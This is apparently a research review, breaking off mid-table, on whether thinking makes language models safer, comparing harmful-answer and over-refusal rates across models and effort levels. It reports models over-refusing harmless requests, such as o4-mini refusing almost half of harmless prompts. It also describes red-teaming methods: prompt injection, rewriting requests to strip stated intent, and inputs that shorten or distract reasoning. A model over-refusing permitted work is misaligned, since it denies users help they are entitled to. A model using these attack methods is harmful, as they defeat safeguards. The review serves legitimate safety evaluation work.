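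Those differences are large. Qwen3-235B deliberated in 85% of its traces, DeepSeek's R1 in 68% and OpenAI's o4-mini in only 26%. On prompts where both Qwen3-235B and R1 deliberated, R1 was right on 95% of the harmful ones and 73% of the harmless ones, while Qwen3-235B managed 86% and 57%. Two models can both weigh the arguments in writing and differ widely in how well they decide. (Comparisons of the same model with thinking on and off are a separate matter.)

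The labels are uncertain. GPT-4o-mini classified all the traces and was also one of the three models that labelled the check sample of 150. At least two of the three agreed on 98% of the sample, but random labels would produce such a majority about 86% of the time, given three categories in the proportions found in the sample. GPT-4o-mini's agreement with the majority was 0.65 on Cohen's kappa, the two-rater counterpart of Fleiss' kappa, but this is inflated because its own vote helped to form the majority. Fleiss' kappa for all three models was the 0.48 mentioned earlier.

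The mistakes also seem to go in one direction. Of 92 traces that GPT-4o-mini labelled deliberative, the majority moved 18 to assessment, and it moved none from assessment to deliberative. The paper simulated this error 1,000 times by relabelling a random 20% of all deliberative traces as assessment. Accuracy for assessment traces shifted to about 69% on harmful prompts and 90% on harmless ones, and the overall pattern held every time. But real labelling errors may not be random. If most of the mislabelled traces ended in refusal, for example, correcting them would change the figures more.

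The finding may also be circular. GPT-4o-mini saw only the trace and not the final response, but a trace often reveals the decision. The paper's example of an assessment trace already includes a plan to give "practical tips". If the classifier tends to label such traces as assessment, that category will be skewed toward cases where the model complied. It would then score well on harmless prompts, where compliance is right, and badly on harmful ones, where it is wrong, even if weighing both sides had no effect on the decision. The paper replies that deliberative traces contain arguments on both sides and that the gap also appears within individual models on identical prompts. It acknowledges that a better check would hide the language that reveals the decision.

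### Emergencies mentioned in passing

A harmless request can also call for safety reasoning if the user is in danger. Lanzeray, Meilliez and colleagues (2026), in *MortalMATH*, tested whether models notice this danger. They placed ten fairly difficult algebra problems after each of 15 descriptions of the user's situation, making 150 prompts. Every description ended with "Anyway, can you help me with this assignment".

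The situations had five levels of urgency, with three descriptions at each:

| Level | Example |
|---|---|
| 1. Distraction | The user is in a noisy airport |
| 2. Discomfort | The user is walking home in the dark |
| 3. Impairment | The user is dictating while driving on a highway |
| 4. Severe distress | The user's face is going numb and the room smells of burnt toast |
| 5. Extreme | A cobra bit the user ten minutes ago |

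The researchers counted a response as a refusal to do the maths if it had no boxed final answer, the standard format for such problems. The refusal rate of Llama 3.1 8B, a small, ordinary chat model from Meta, rose with the danger, approaching 80% at the highest levels. Qwen3-32B and GPT-5 nano kept solving more than 95% of the problems. Qwen3-32B and GPT-4.1 nano almost never refused, even at level 5. When one user mentioned the smell of burnt toast, Qwen3-32B began by setting up the polynomial.

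Reasoning models also kept writing large numbers of thinking tokens in the emergencies, and often took 10 to 15 seconds to answer. In this test, they thought for long enough to notice the danger but used the time for algebra. The delay is short compared with the time it takes someone with a snakebite to reach a hospital. The larger problem is that the answer may be only a solved equation, and the user may keep working instead of calling for help.

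The box test overstates how often models ignored the danger. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite often told the user to call emergency services, then solved the problem, then repeated the warning. The test counts such a response as completing the task, even though the user saw the warning first. Some scenarios also have no clear right answer. In another level 5 example, the user's parachute has failed, and they may not have time to read any reply.

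Lanzeray and colleagues suggest that training models to solve problems with checkable answers teaches them never to stop, because that training rarely rewards leaving a solvable problem unsolved. They acknowledge that their results can't prove this. They count GPT-4.1 nano among the reasoning models, but *When does chain-of-thought improve safety?* lists the closely related GPT-4.1 Mini as an ordinary chat model and reports no detected hidden reasoning tokens in its responses. If GPT-4.1 nano doesn't write a reasoning trace either, its failures must have another cause. All the models tested were also fairly small, so the results may not apply to the strongest models.

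An instruction to put the user's safety above everything else made Llama and Gemini refuse the maths more often, but had little effect on Qwen3-32B. Noticing the danger may also not be enough to produce a safe reply. In one case from *Lost in Delusion* (2026), Qwen3-30B correctly assessed the distress of a simulated user who had stopped taking her medicine and wanted to die, but still wrote a reply that supported her decision.

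### Harm the model has to infer

The users in *MortalMATH* state what is happening to them. *SEAM* (2026) tests agents that operate a computer by reading its screen, and some of its tasks are dangerous only because of something the agent sees along the way. With thinking on, the open models and several flagship models carried out the harmful action in 17.5% to 51.9% of these tasks. When the researchers added one sentence about the hazard to the user's instruction, the rate for general-purpose models fell to between 1.1% and 22.0%. The agents could evidently avoid the harm once it was pointed out, so their main failure was not connecting what they saw to the danger on their own. Five configurations of proprietary models took the harmful action in at most 3.6% of the tasks, even without the added sentence.

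Text-only tests show a similar gap. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) compared harmful requests stated in full with ones that the model must piece together from fragments. Without added text, models responded safely to 100% of the full requests but to an average of only 52% to 60% of the fragmented ones. Surrounding the full requests with 64,000 tokens of other material lowered the rate only to 95%, so having to infer the request reduced safe responses far more than the added text did.

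A model may have to reason at length to connect the fragments, and it can work out what the user wants without considering whether to help.

### Ambiguous requests

When a request has both a harmful and a harmless reading, a model ideally considers both before it decides. Kim and Kumar (2026) argue in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* that current models rarely do this. They gave 1,000 harmful prompts to four open models: Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen3-4B, OLMo3-7B and GPT-OSS-20B. They used an automatic moderation tool to score the harmfulness of each reasoning trace and each final answer.

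In all four models, most traces had very low harmfulness scores. When a trace became harmful, the answer tended to be harmful too, and the models seldom recovered. Kim and Kumar contrast this with mathematics, where a model can follow a wrong idea, notice the mistake and go back. They conclude that safety reasoning often acts as a "rubber stamp" on a decision the model has already made. They propose a training method that rewards exploring harmful ideas in the trace and then giving a safe answer.

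The measurement is weaker evidence about ambiguous requests than that conclusion suggests because, as Kim and Kumar say, the prompts weren't ambiguous. A quick refusal is the right response to a request that is almost certainly harmful. The moderation tool also scores harmful content, not whether the model considered a harmful reading of the request. A model could write "this person may want to hurt someone, or may be writing a novel" and weigh both possibilities without producing harmful content. This could explain why *When does chain-of-thought improve safety?* classed 61% of its traces as deliberative while Kim and Kumar found little exploration.

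The lack of recovery also has more than one possible explanation. Harmful reasoning may lead to a harmful answer, or the model may misjudge the request and therefore write both a harmful trace and a harmful answer. Testing the claim about ambiguity would require using prompts with two plausible readings and checking whether the trace mentions both.

Special training can make the length of a model's reasoning depend more on how ambiguous a request is. A model trained this way in *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (2025) reasoned least about requests for hate speech, which are clearly harmful, and most about less clear-cut requests for advice normally given by professionals.

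A model can also resolve ambiguity by asking the user. In cybersecurity tests, Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 tended to raise concerns about a request's goal early in the conversation, for instance by asking what the work was for before starting it. The older Sonnet 4.6 more often helped with each step until it reached a clearly harmful one, and by then it might already have done much of the work. In surveillance tests, Sonnet 5 agreed to build a set of categories for profiling people but declined to apply them to real social media posts.

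A user with bad intentions can lie in reply to such a question. Anthropic's experts based these observations on reading transcripts, and the company gives no figures for how often Sonnet 5 asks. The observations also don't show how much the model thought before asking. Single-message tests would miss the benefit of asking, since the user never gets to answer. In those tests, without a system prompt, Sonnet 5 responded harmlessly to 96.65% of harmful requests, slightly worse than Sonnet 4.6's 97.71%, and refused 0.59% of harmless ones, slightly more than Sonnet 4.6's 0.40%.

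## Does turning thinking on help a model tell harmful requests from harmless ones?

Turning thinking on helps some models and makes others worse. It slightly improved the decisions of several Claude models in Anthropic's tests, while Alibaba's Qwen3 models gave more harmful answers with thinking on in one independent test. Some researchers study the effect by switching thinking on and off in a single model. Others compare a reasoning model with an ordinary chat model from the same developer, which is easier to do, but the results are harder to interpret.

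### Reasoning models and their chat counterparts

*When does chain-of-thought improve safety?* compares 18 models, counting wrong refusals as well as harmful answers. Ten of the models form five pairs, each with one reasoning model and one chat model. Each of three runs used 100 openly harmful prompts from HarmBench and 100 harmless lookalikes from OR-Bench, both standard collections. The table shows averages over the three runs, with the reasoning model's figure first in each cell.

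| Reasoning model / chat model | Refused harmful | Refused harmless | Cal | Difference in Cal (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 / DeepSeek V3 | 85% / 78% | 14% / 24% | 0.71 / 0.54 | +0.17 (+0.10 to +0.25) |
| QwQ 32B / Qwen 2.5 72B | 78% / 75% | 4% / 3% | 0.74 / 0.72 | +0.03 (−0.03 to +0.08) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash / Gemini 2.0 Flash | 91% / 97% | 39% / 32% | 0.52 / 0.65 | −0.13 (−0.20 to −0.06) |
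| Qwen3 235B Thinking / Instruct | 89% / 95% | 46% / 31% | 0.43 / 0.65 | −0.22 (−0.30 to −0.14) |
| o4-mini / GPT-4.1 Mini | 96% / 90% | 49% / 7% | 0.47 / 0.83 | −0.36 (−0.43 to −0.30) |

Only R1 did clearly better than its chat counterpart, while o4-mini and Qwen3 235B Thinking did clearly worse than theirs. The interval for Gemini also excludes zero, but the paper counts that pair as a tie because one run can reliably detect only differences of about 0.14 or more. The average difference across the five pairs is −0.10, but the pairs vary so much that the overall difference is not statistically significant.

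o4-mini looks very different depending on the measure. Ranked by refusals of harmful prompts, it comes third of 17 models, behind Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, and GPT-4.1 Mini comes seventh. Ranked by Cal, GPT-4.1 Mini comes first and o4-mini sixteenth, because o4-mini also refused almost half of the harmless prompts. The paper cites an earlier evaluation of 32 models that found reasoning models generally safer, but that evaluation measured only ASR.

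A company might still have reason to choose o4-mini. Per 100 prompts of each kind, it refused six more harmful ones than GPT-4.1 Mini and 42 more harmless ones. It therefore has the lower expected loss if a percentage point of ASR is more than seven times as bad as a point of ORR. If 5% of requests are harmful, wrongly helping has to be more than 133 times as bad as wrongly refusing. Qwen3 235B Thinking and Gemini 2.5 Flash do worse than their counterparts however the two kinds of mistake are weighted, since each made more mistakes on both harmful and harmless prompts. R1 made fewer mistakes than V3 on both.

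### What the pairs can't separate

Most of the pairs differ in more than whether the model thinks. QwQ has less than half the parameters of Qwen 2.5 72B, and the two Gemini models belong to different generations. R1 and V3 had different training, as did o4-mini and GPT-4.1 Mini. Any of these differences could change how often a model refuses.

The paper presents the Qwen3 pair as its strongest comparison and describes the two versions as one base model with thinking turned on or off, but it also lists them as two separate models. If Alibaba gave each version its own final training, that training could explain the gap just as well as thinking could.

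The chat and reasoning versions of Qwen3 reached different verdicts on 140 of 600 prompts, and the chat version was right on 103 of those. In 78.6% of these 103 cases, the reasoning version's trace weighed both sides, which the paper takes as a sign that overthinking leads the model to worse decisions. But 85% of all the reasoning version's traces weighed both sides, so such traces were no more common in these 103 cases than overall.

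R1's advantage is also less secure than its interval suggests. The main tests set the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses each token, to zero. At a temperature of 0.7, R1's over-refusal rate doubled from 14% to 28% and its Cal fell to 0.60. The paper didn't test V3 at that temperature, so we don't know whether R1's lead shrank. When the paper classified the first run's responses by keywords, a cruder method than using a language model, R1 led V3 by only 0.06.

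The prompts are also extreme cases, with no ambiguous requests. In a smaller test, the paper replaced the harmless prompts with 25 real messages to ChatGPT that weren't toxic but had set off a moderation filter. The harmful prompts were 25 from HarmBench. No reasoning model scored below its non-reasoning counterpart, and o4-mini and GPT-4.1 Mini made no mistakes. With so few prompts, the standard error of each Cal score is about 0.14, so the test could easily miss a moderate difference. Still, the test suggests that o4-mini's high over-refusal rate wouldn't carry over to ordinary sensitive questions.

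The paper was an anonymous submission to COLM 2026, a conference on language models. In April 2026, the summary page for *When does chain-of-thought improve safety?* did not list a place of publication.

### Switching thinking on and off

Testing the same model with thinking on and off removes differences in size, age and training. Mao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) did this with three Qwen3 models in *When Models Outthink Their Safety*. They gave the models 2,000 harmful queries from WildJailbreak, a collection for testing whether models resist attempts to bypass their safeguards, and judged the answers with an automatic safety classifier from Meta.

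Turning thinking on raised the share of harmful answers in all three models, from 35.4% to 41.4% in the 8-billion-parameter model, from 32.3% to 35.6% in the 14-billion one, and from 30.9% to 41.5% in the 32-billion one. The increase in the 14-billion model is just over two standard errors if the two sets of answers are treated as separate samples, but the other two increases are too large to be chance. Mao and colleagues suggest that explicit reasoning may give a model more opportunities to justify an unsafe response.

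The test had no harmless queries, so it couldn't measure over-refusal. If thinking also lowered the 32-billion-parameter model's over-refusal rate by more than 10.6 points, its Cal would have risen.

Other tests of the same model family gave different results. Gao and colleagues found that thinking made the smallest Qwen3 model (0.6 billion parameters) and the 235-billion-parameter model riskier. But mid-sized models refused more of the harmful requests with thinking on, and their answers were harder to act on. This test had no harmless requests either.

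*You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), a study of how models phrase refusals, found that turning thinking on had almost no effect on how often they refuse. Across Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-32B, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3, the rate of openly declining to help changed by at most 1.5 percentage points. Thinking did change what Qwen3-32B wrote when it declined. The share of its refusals with no explanation fell from 18.3% to 8.9%, and the share that gave an ethical reason rose from 75.4% to 82.9%. A user could easily take the fuller explanation as a sign of a more careful decision, even though the model refused about as often as before. This change in explanations didn't hold across the other three models.

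*Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (2025) found that the models it tested with a thinking switch only partly suppress reasoning when thinking is off. On a set of competition mathematics problems, Qwen3-8B wrote an average of 11,394 tokens with thinking on and 4,062 with it off. Turning thinking off also lowered its accuracy from 63% to 24%. If a model still works through a doubtful request in its visible response when thinking is off, comparing the two modes will understate the effect of written reasoning.

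Telling a model not to reason is even less dependable. *When does chain-of-thought improve safety?* tested seven reasoning models with an instruction to answer directly, and only o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash did so. Gemini's Cal barely changed, from 0.54 to 0.52, but o4-mini's fell from 0.45 to 0.22. o4-mini may benefit from thinking, even though it makes worse decisions than GPT-4.1 Mini, but this drop is weak evidence of that. Four of the five models that kept reasoning despite the instruction also lost between 0.17 and 0.31, so the instruction evidently affects decisions in some other way, which could account for o4-mini's whole loss.

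### What OpenAI and Anthropic report

OpenAI published results for two GPT-5 models on jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals. The reasoning model, gpt-5-thinking, did better than the fast chat model, gpt-5-main, in every category. The table converts the scores into the share of responses that broke OpenAI's rules.

| Type of request | gpt-5-thinking | gpt-5-main | o3 | GPT-4o |
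|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-violent crime | 0.5% | 6.6% | 1.5% | 6.3% |
| Violence | 0.1% | 5.2% | 0.8% | 4.5% |
| Abuse, disinformation and hate | 0.1% | 2.2% | 0.5% | 1.9% |
| Sexual content | 0.5% | 3.3% | 0.9% | 3.9% |

The older reasoning model, o3, beat the older chat model, GPT-4o, by similar margins. OpenAI compares each GPT-5 model only with its predecessor, and the reasoning and chat models are separate models rather than one model in two modes. OpenAI also gives no over-refusal rate with the jailbreak results. This matters because a very low ASR can come with many wrong refusals, as it did for OpenAI's o4-mini.

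The figures in Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 avoid both problems. They cover four models, each tested in its default mode, which answers quickly, and with extended thinking. Anthropic used two sets of harmful and harmless requests. The standard set has about 6,000 handwritten prompts in seven languages. The harder set has 140,000 machine-written prompts in English, in which the harmful requests hide their intent better and the harmless ones come with elaborate justifications. In the table, the default figure comes before the extended thinking figure, and a successful attack is any response that Anthropic didn't count as harmless.

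| Model | Prompts | ASR | ORR | Change in Cal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | Standard | 0.47% → 0.26% | 0.80% → 0.56% | +0.005 |
| Opus 4.5 | Standard | 0.43% → 0.18% | 0.74% → 0.93% | +0.001 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | Standard | 2.63% → 1.47% | 0.10% → 0.07% | +0.012 |
| Haiku 4.5 | Standard | 1.55% → 1.05% | 0.33% → 0.20% | +0.006 |
| Opus 4.6 | Harder | 0.89% → 0.75% | 0.06% → 0.02% | +0.002 |
| Opus 4.5 | Harder | 0.87% → 0.58% | 0.95% → 0.71% | +0.005 |
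| Sonnet 4.5 | Harder | 1.56% → 1.65% | 11.69% → 5.32% | +0.063 |
| Haiku 4.5 | Harder | 0.95% → 1.81% | 7.15% → 4.87% | +0.014 |

Cal rose in all eight comparisons, although the smallest gain is within the margin of error. Both error rates fell in five of them, so the models weren't simply becoming stricter or more lenient. Most of the gains are tiny because the models made few mistakes to begin with.

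The large gain for Sonnet 4.5 comes almost entirely from fewer wrong refusals. Extended thinking more than halved its refusals of the harder harmless prompts. Anthropic found that this model tends to treat a long, detailed justification as an attempt to fake a legitimate purpose. In one example, it refused to list common symptoms of chemical exposure for a medical student, partly because the student had described the assignment so thoroughly.

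Thinking made Haiku 4.5 more lenient on the harder prompts. Its attack success rate (ASR) nearly doubled, while its over-refusal rate (ORR) fell by about a third. If 5% of requests are harmful and wrongly helping is 20 times as bad as wrongly refusing, thinking lowers the expected loss per request from about 0.077 to 0.064. If wrongly helping is 1,000 times as bad, thinking raises the loss from about 0.54 to 0.95, so users would be safer with it off.

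Anthropic's later card for Claude Sonnet 5, from June 2026, can't be used to compare results with and without thinking. For models that can run either way, Anthropic reports one aggregate figure for the two modes. For its Fable and Mythos models, which always think, it reports results with thinking on. Sonnet 5's over-refusal rate of 0.59% could therefore mean 0.59% in both modes, or almost 1.2% in one and nearly zero in the other. In the earlier card, Sonnet 4.5's overall refusal rate on the harder harmless prompts was 8.50%, but that average doesn't describe either mode well.

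Averaging also makes models harder to compare. Claude Fable 5 refused only 0.01% of harmless requests, far fewer than Sonnet 5, but its figure covers only runs with thinking on, while Sonnet 5's also includes runs with thinking off. A reader can't tell how much of the difference would remain if both models were thinking. Newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 can't run without thinking, so even a more detailed card couldn't include a comparison of their results with thinking on and off.

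### Why the results disagree

Training probably explains much of the disagreement. Mao et al. and OpenAI both used prompts meant to get past a model's safeguards, but thinking was associated with more harmful answers in Qwen3 and fewer in OpenAI's models. Difficult prompts alone can't explain these opposite results. OpenAI says it uses reasoning to help its models follow its safety policies, so its models may have learned to use some of their thinking to consider those policies. A model without such training might use that thinking to work out how to help.

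Training can greatly change how often a model refuses requests, even when thinking stays on. In *When does chain-of-thought improve safety?*, OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini refused 60% of harmful prompts and 3% of harmless ones, while o4-mini, the model it replaced, refused 96% and 49%. Both models think before they answer, so the presence of thinking can't explain the difference. Part of it may come from OpenAI's move to safe-completions. The paper's grader counts a response with warnings as compliance if it answers the core question, so some of GPT-5 Mini's apparent failures could be partial answers that OpenAI would consider safe.

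The disagreement over Qwen3 suggests that the choice of prompts matters too. Mao and colleagues chose queries from a collection of attempts to defeat safeguards, whereas Gao and colleagues graded their harmful requests by severity. If thinking mostly helps a mid-sized model act on dangers it can already detect, it would lower risk more on plain requests than on disguised ones. Neither team tested this explanation by giving the same models plain and disguised versions of each request. Claude's results were also mixed. On the harder harmful prompts, thinking helped both Opus models but hurt Haiku 4.5.

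Finally, only some of the tests count over-refusal, so a model may score better on the others just by refusing more. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) warns that current defences for reasoning models may mainly make them refuse more, instead of improving how well they tell harmful requests from harmless ones. Developers can make a model refuse more without having it think more. Adding the Claude app's system prompt, a set of standing instructions, raised Sonnet 5's rate of harmless responses to harmful requests from 96.65% to 99.20%, and its over-refusal rate from 0.59% to 1.54%.

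Researchers could therefore make the comparison fairer by adjusting the instructions until the model refused the same share of harmful requests with thinking on and off, and then checking which mode refused fewer harmless ones. For o4-mini and GPT-4.1 Mini, this would mean making GPT-4.1 Mini strict enough to refuse 96% of the harmful prompts. If its over-refusal rate then stayed well below 49%, o4-mini's extra caution would no longer be a reason to choose it.

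## Does a higher thinking effort make a model safer?

More thinking effort usually makes a model better at following a clear rule when someone tries to make it break that rule. The benefit is less reliable when the rule is open to interpretation. Extra thinking barely changed how often small open models refused harmful requests. The main experiments on effort measured attacks but not how often models refused harmless requests, so models that became harder to misuse may simply have been refusing more.

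To test whether thinking effort affects safety, researchers keep the same model and the same kinds of request, change the effort level, and record how often the model fails. The shape of the curve matters because customers pay for every thinking token, and the last few thousand may do little to reduce failures.

### Clear rules and loopholes

In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) tested o1-preview and o1-mini, two of OpenAI's early reasoning models. They asked the models for different amounts of reasoning and measured how often attacks succeeded at each level. They did not train the models to resist these attacks.

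Many of the tasks had one right answer and an unambiguous rule to follow. In one group, the model had to solve a maths problem and ignore a marked block of text, which an attacker used to try to make it answer 42, add one to the correct answer, or multiply it by seven. In another task, the model had to answer a question using a web page where the attacker had inserted instructions to output a particular word instead.

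One attacker was a language model that could try up to 25 times and learn from its failures. Another optimised the input using direct access to the target model's internals, which ordinary customers don't have. For a fixed amount of attacker effort, the success rate of attacks on the maths tasks generally fell towards zero as the model reasoned more. It also reached zero in most of the web-page tests. More reasoning helped in nearly every task even against the optimised inputs, though it helped least when the maths was hard and the attacker's goal was easy.

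As the model reasoned more, the attack's success rate sometimes rose before it fell. With very little reasoning, the model apparently couldn't follow an instruction to multiply the correct answer by seven, so the attack failed. Comparing only the lowest levels of reasoning would have suggested that thinking makes a model less safe.

For requests about harmful subjects, the effect of more reasoning depended on whether the attacker could change the request. In one test, the researchers combined 60 requests that violated OpenAI's policies with 35 known attack techniques and scored the worst tenth of the responses to each request. This score improved almost steadily with more reasoning. In another test, the attacking language model could rewrite the request in any way that might draw out relevant information, and it succeeded within a few attempts at every level of reasoning.

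Zaremba and colleagues attribute the second result to loopholes in the policy rather than weak reasoning. Early on, the attacker usually tried removing the stated bad purpose from the request. This often left a general question with legitimate uses, which OpenAI's policy allowed the model to answer. The automatic grader then compared the answer with the original harmful request and counted the attack as successful. If the model had already applied the policy correctly, thinking longer would lead to the same answer. The researchers compare the model to a judge and the policy to the law, since more time can make a judge more reliable but can't close a gap in the law.

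The researchers based this explanation on reading sample responses, and some of their examples support it. In one, the model described how people had plagiarised academic work in the past. The grader counted this as help with wrongdoing, but the researchers found nothing illicit in it. But information that helps someone do harm is just as dangerous when a policy permits it. Longer thinking can't reveal a purpose that the rewritten request no longer shows, so the developer would have to change the policy or find out more about the user.

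### Forty human attackers

The same team also had 40 people who specialise in attacking models try to make o1-preview break OpenAI's policies on erotic content, illicit behaviour, extremism and self-harm. The testers didn't know which of five effort levels they were testing, and the researchers randomised the order and rotated testers between batches. The testers worked at each level until they had 20 successful prompts. The researchers then tried each of these prompts at the other four levels, so every level was also tested with 80 prompts that had worked at another level.

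| Effort level | Transferred attacks that succeeded | Average attempts per success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | 36% | 11.0 |
| 2 | 30% | 16.8 |
| 3 | 21% | 15.6 |
| 4 | 20% | 15.9 |
| 5 (highest) | 19% | 22.6 |

The chance that any one attempt would succeed fell from about 9% at the lowest effort level to about 4% at the highest. Higher effort therefore roughly doubled the work of breaking the model, but a skilled person could still do it in an afternoon. On the maths tasks, by contrast, the attack success rate approached zero.

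The averages are also imprecise because each is based on only 20 successes. If every attempt were independent, the difference between the lowest and highest levels would be about two standard errors, and the small reversals among levels 2, 3 and 4 would not be evidence of real differences.

The transfer figures probably overstate the benefit of higher effort, because the levels weren't tested on identical prompts. Levels 1 and 5 shared 60 of their 80 prompts. The other 20 for level 1 had beaten level 5, so they were probably strong prompts, while the other 20 for level 5 had beaten level 1. Comparing the results on the shared 60 alone would remove this problem.

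Still, the test fits the researchers' explanation of the loopholes. Expert judges decided whether each response broke OpenAI's policies, so a response the policies allowed wouldn't count as a success. By that standard, more thinking effort did help with harmful content.

### When the model thinks less or more than expected

How much a model thinks depends on the input as well as the effort setting. Zaremba and colleagues found that an attacker can write an input that makes a reasoning model think less, which makes it easier to manipulate. The attack greatly reduced o1-mini's thinking and worked well against it, but had less effect on o1-preview.

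The provider can detect this kind of attack, because a monitor can flag an unusually small number of thinking tokens without interpreting the trace. The monitor needs a baseline for how much thinking a request normally gets, though, since an efficient model also produces a short trace for an easy question. Most of the other attacks in the study didn't noticeably change the amount of thinking, and some increased it, so they must have worked in another way.

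At each effort setting, the researchers also compared the 5% of cases where the model thought the longest with cases where it thought for a median amount. The long cases failed more often at every setting except the lowest. The researchers call this "nerd sniping", a term for distracting a clever person with an interesting problem, and suggest that the model had become stuck in unproductive loops.

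This finding is compatible with the benefit of higher settings. Researchers choose the setting, but a trace's length at that setting depends partly on the input. Harder attacks could produce both longer traces and more failures, as hard questions may do in other tests. But the automated attacker sometimes found inputs that made the model reason at length about something irrelevant, so distraction probably explains some of the failures.

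### Harm scattered through a long text

In *Is Reasoning Capability Enough for Safety in Long-Context Language Models?* (also titled *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*), Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026) varied thinking effort on requests whose harm the model had to infer. They split harmful requests into two, three or four fragments, scattered them through text from old books, and asked a neutral question that required the model to combine them. The effort results come from OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B.

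| Effort | Safe responses, no added text | Safe responses, 64,000 tokens | Safe responses, overall average | Average thinking tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 72% | 12% | 27.0% | about 50 |
| Medium | 91% | 40% | 64.6% | 220 |
| High | 92% | 63% | 80.4% | 599 |

Going from low to medium effort raised the share of safe responses by about 22 percentage points for every 100 extra thinking tokens. Going from medium to high raised it by only about 4 points per 100 tokens. The benefit of high effort over medium also depended on how much text surrounded the request, from 1 point with no surrounding text to 23 points in the longest texts. Fu and colleagues conclude that any fixed setting will either waste tokens on some requests or leave the model unsafe on others.

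The number of fragments mattered mainly at low effort, where the model responded safely to 31% of the two-fragment requests and 21% of the four-fragment ones. At high effort, both figures were about 80%. The researchers suggest that at low effort the model uses most of its reasoning to assemble the request and has little left to judge it. Assembly itself doesn't seem to be the obstacle, since GPT-OSS-120B correctly pieced together scattered fragments of harmless tasks from similar subject areas at least 95% of the time.

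The test with harmless tasks also provides some evidence about over-refusal, since a model that refused many of them couldn't have scored so well. But the test appears to have used the model's default setting, medium effort. At high effort, the model may refuse more harmless requests as well as more harmful ones. Suppose 5% of requests are harmful and wrongly helping is 20 times as bad as wrongly refusing. Ignoring the cost of the tokens, moving from medium to high effort would then be worthwhile only if the over-refusal rate rose by less than about 17 percentage points. If 1 in 1,000 requests were harmful, a rise of about 0.3 points would cancel the benefit.

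An automatic judge scored responses from 1 to 5, and the researchers counted only a 5, complete fulfilment of the harmful request, as unsafe. A response containing clearly prohibited material could score 4 and count as safe, so some of the improvement may come from less complete harmful answers rather than refusals. The scoring was consistent, with three different judges giving the same score to about 96% of responses.

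In one example from the smaller GPT-OSS-20B, the assembled request was for help exploiting a software flaw. At low effort, the model went straight to planning its answer. At medium effort, it considered OpenAI's policy, concluded that an educational description was allowed, and gave a partly harmful answer that scored 4. At high effort, it also leaned towards helping at first, but then recalled that the rules cover hacking and refused. At medium effort, then, the model reasoned about safety but reached the wrong conclusion, and at high effort it corrected a similar mistake. However, one trace at each level can't establish a pattern, and when the researchers hid the same request in a much longer text, the model refused at medium effort.

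A model can recover this way only if it knows rules it can recall. The GPT-OSS models were trained to reason over written safety rules, so the result may not extend to models without such training. Models also differed widely at their default settings. In the longest texts, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 responded safely to between 75% and 82% of the fragmented requests, depending on the number of fragments, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro responded safely to between 11% and 17%.

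A small test of a newer model found almost no effect of effort. Sunglasses' *Anthropic CVP — Run 6* (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.7 the same 13 prompts from a suite of attacks on AI agents at medium, high and extra-high effort. Twelve prompts got the same verdict at all three levels. The model allowed the other request at medium effort, perhaps only in part, and clearly allowed it at the higher levels. No attack succeeded at any level, so higher effort could not have reduced the number of failures. Even if all 13 prompts were attacks, a model that fails on 20% of attacks would resist them all about one time in 18.

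### Small open models

In *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (2025), Wu, Xiang and colleagues examined whether OpenAI's results also hold for small open models. They tested 12 reasoning models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, including versions of DeepSeek's R1, Alibaba's Qwen3 and Microsoft's Phi. They forced each model to think for a chosen number of tokens, from 100 to 16,000, instead of using effort levels. If a model reached the limit, their software ended its reasoning and asked for the final answer. If a model was about to stop early, the software added the word "Wait" to make it continue.

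More thinking helped against two kinds of attack, prompt injection and prompt extraction. In prompt injection, text that the model is processing contains instructions that it should ignore. QwQ-32B, another Alibaba model, ignored about 35% of these instructions with 100 thinking tokens and about 75% with 16,000. In prompt extraction, a user tries to make the model reveal a secret from its instructions. With more thinking, QwQ-32B's success rate at keeping the secret rose from about 60% to 80%.

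On harmful requests, however, more thinking made little difference. Qwen3-8B refused about 70% of them whether it had 100 thinking tokens or 16,000. Wu and colleagues suggest that harmful requests are inherently ambiguous, which would limit how much further reasoning can help.

Ambiguity may not be the main reason, because the requests came from SORRY-Bench, where many kinds of harmful request are stated openly. The model often had little to work out, and if it recognises the danger at all, it may do so within 100 tokens. SORRY-Bench also ranges from malware to personal insults, and developers may never have trained their models to refuse some of the milder categories.

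The tests also differed in where the rules came from. In the injection test, the prompt included a rule to ignore any other instructions in the data, and the researchers credit that rule for much of the improvement. For harmful requests, the model had to rely on whatever rules it learned in training. Repeating the experiment with a written safety policy in the prompt would show whether the lack of a written rule was the problem. The experiment would also need harmless requests to check for over-refusal.

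Forcing a token budget on a model's reasoning is not the same as lowering its effort setting. A model whose reasoning is cut off after 100 tokens may have to answer mid-thought, whereas a model at low effort can plan a short trace. Some of the improvement as the budget rises from 100 tokens could come from letting the model finish its reasoning.

### Does the model need to understand the input first?

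Extra thinking can't correct a mistake if the model misread the input from the start. OpenAI's researchers found a sign of this when they gave an image-reading version of o1 pictures that an attacker had subtly distorted. *Get Rich or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei and colleagues, 2025) reports that the model misidentified 46% of the pictures, and that maximum reasoning lowered this only to 39%.

McDonald and colleagues propose an explanation called the Robustness from Inference Compute Hypothesis (RICH), which holds that extra computation protects a model more when the components of an attacked input are closer to the model's training data. For example, a model that has learned to read distorted images can apply its instructions to a new one. But if a model mistakes a bird for a swimmer, it will use the extra computation to reason about the wrong object.

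The researchers first compared three similar image-reading models with different amounts of training on attacked images. An attack altered a picture step by step until the model described an object wrongly. The researchers repeated an instruction that conflicted with the attacker's goal, as a crude way to add computation. The table shows the average number of steps the attack needed without the instruction and with five repetitions.

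| Model | Training on attacked images | Small distortions | Large distortions |
|---|---|---|---|
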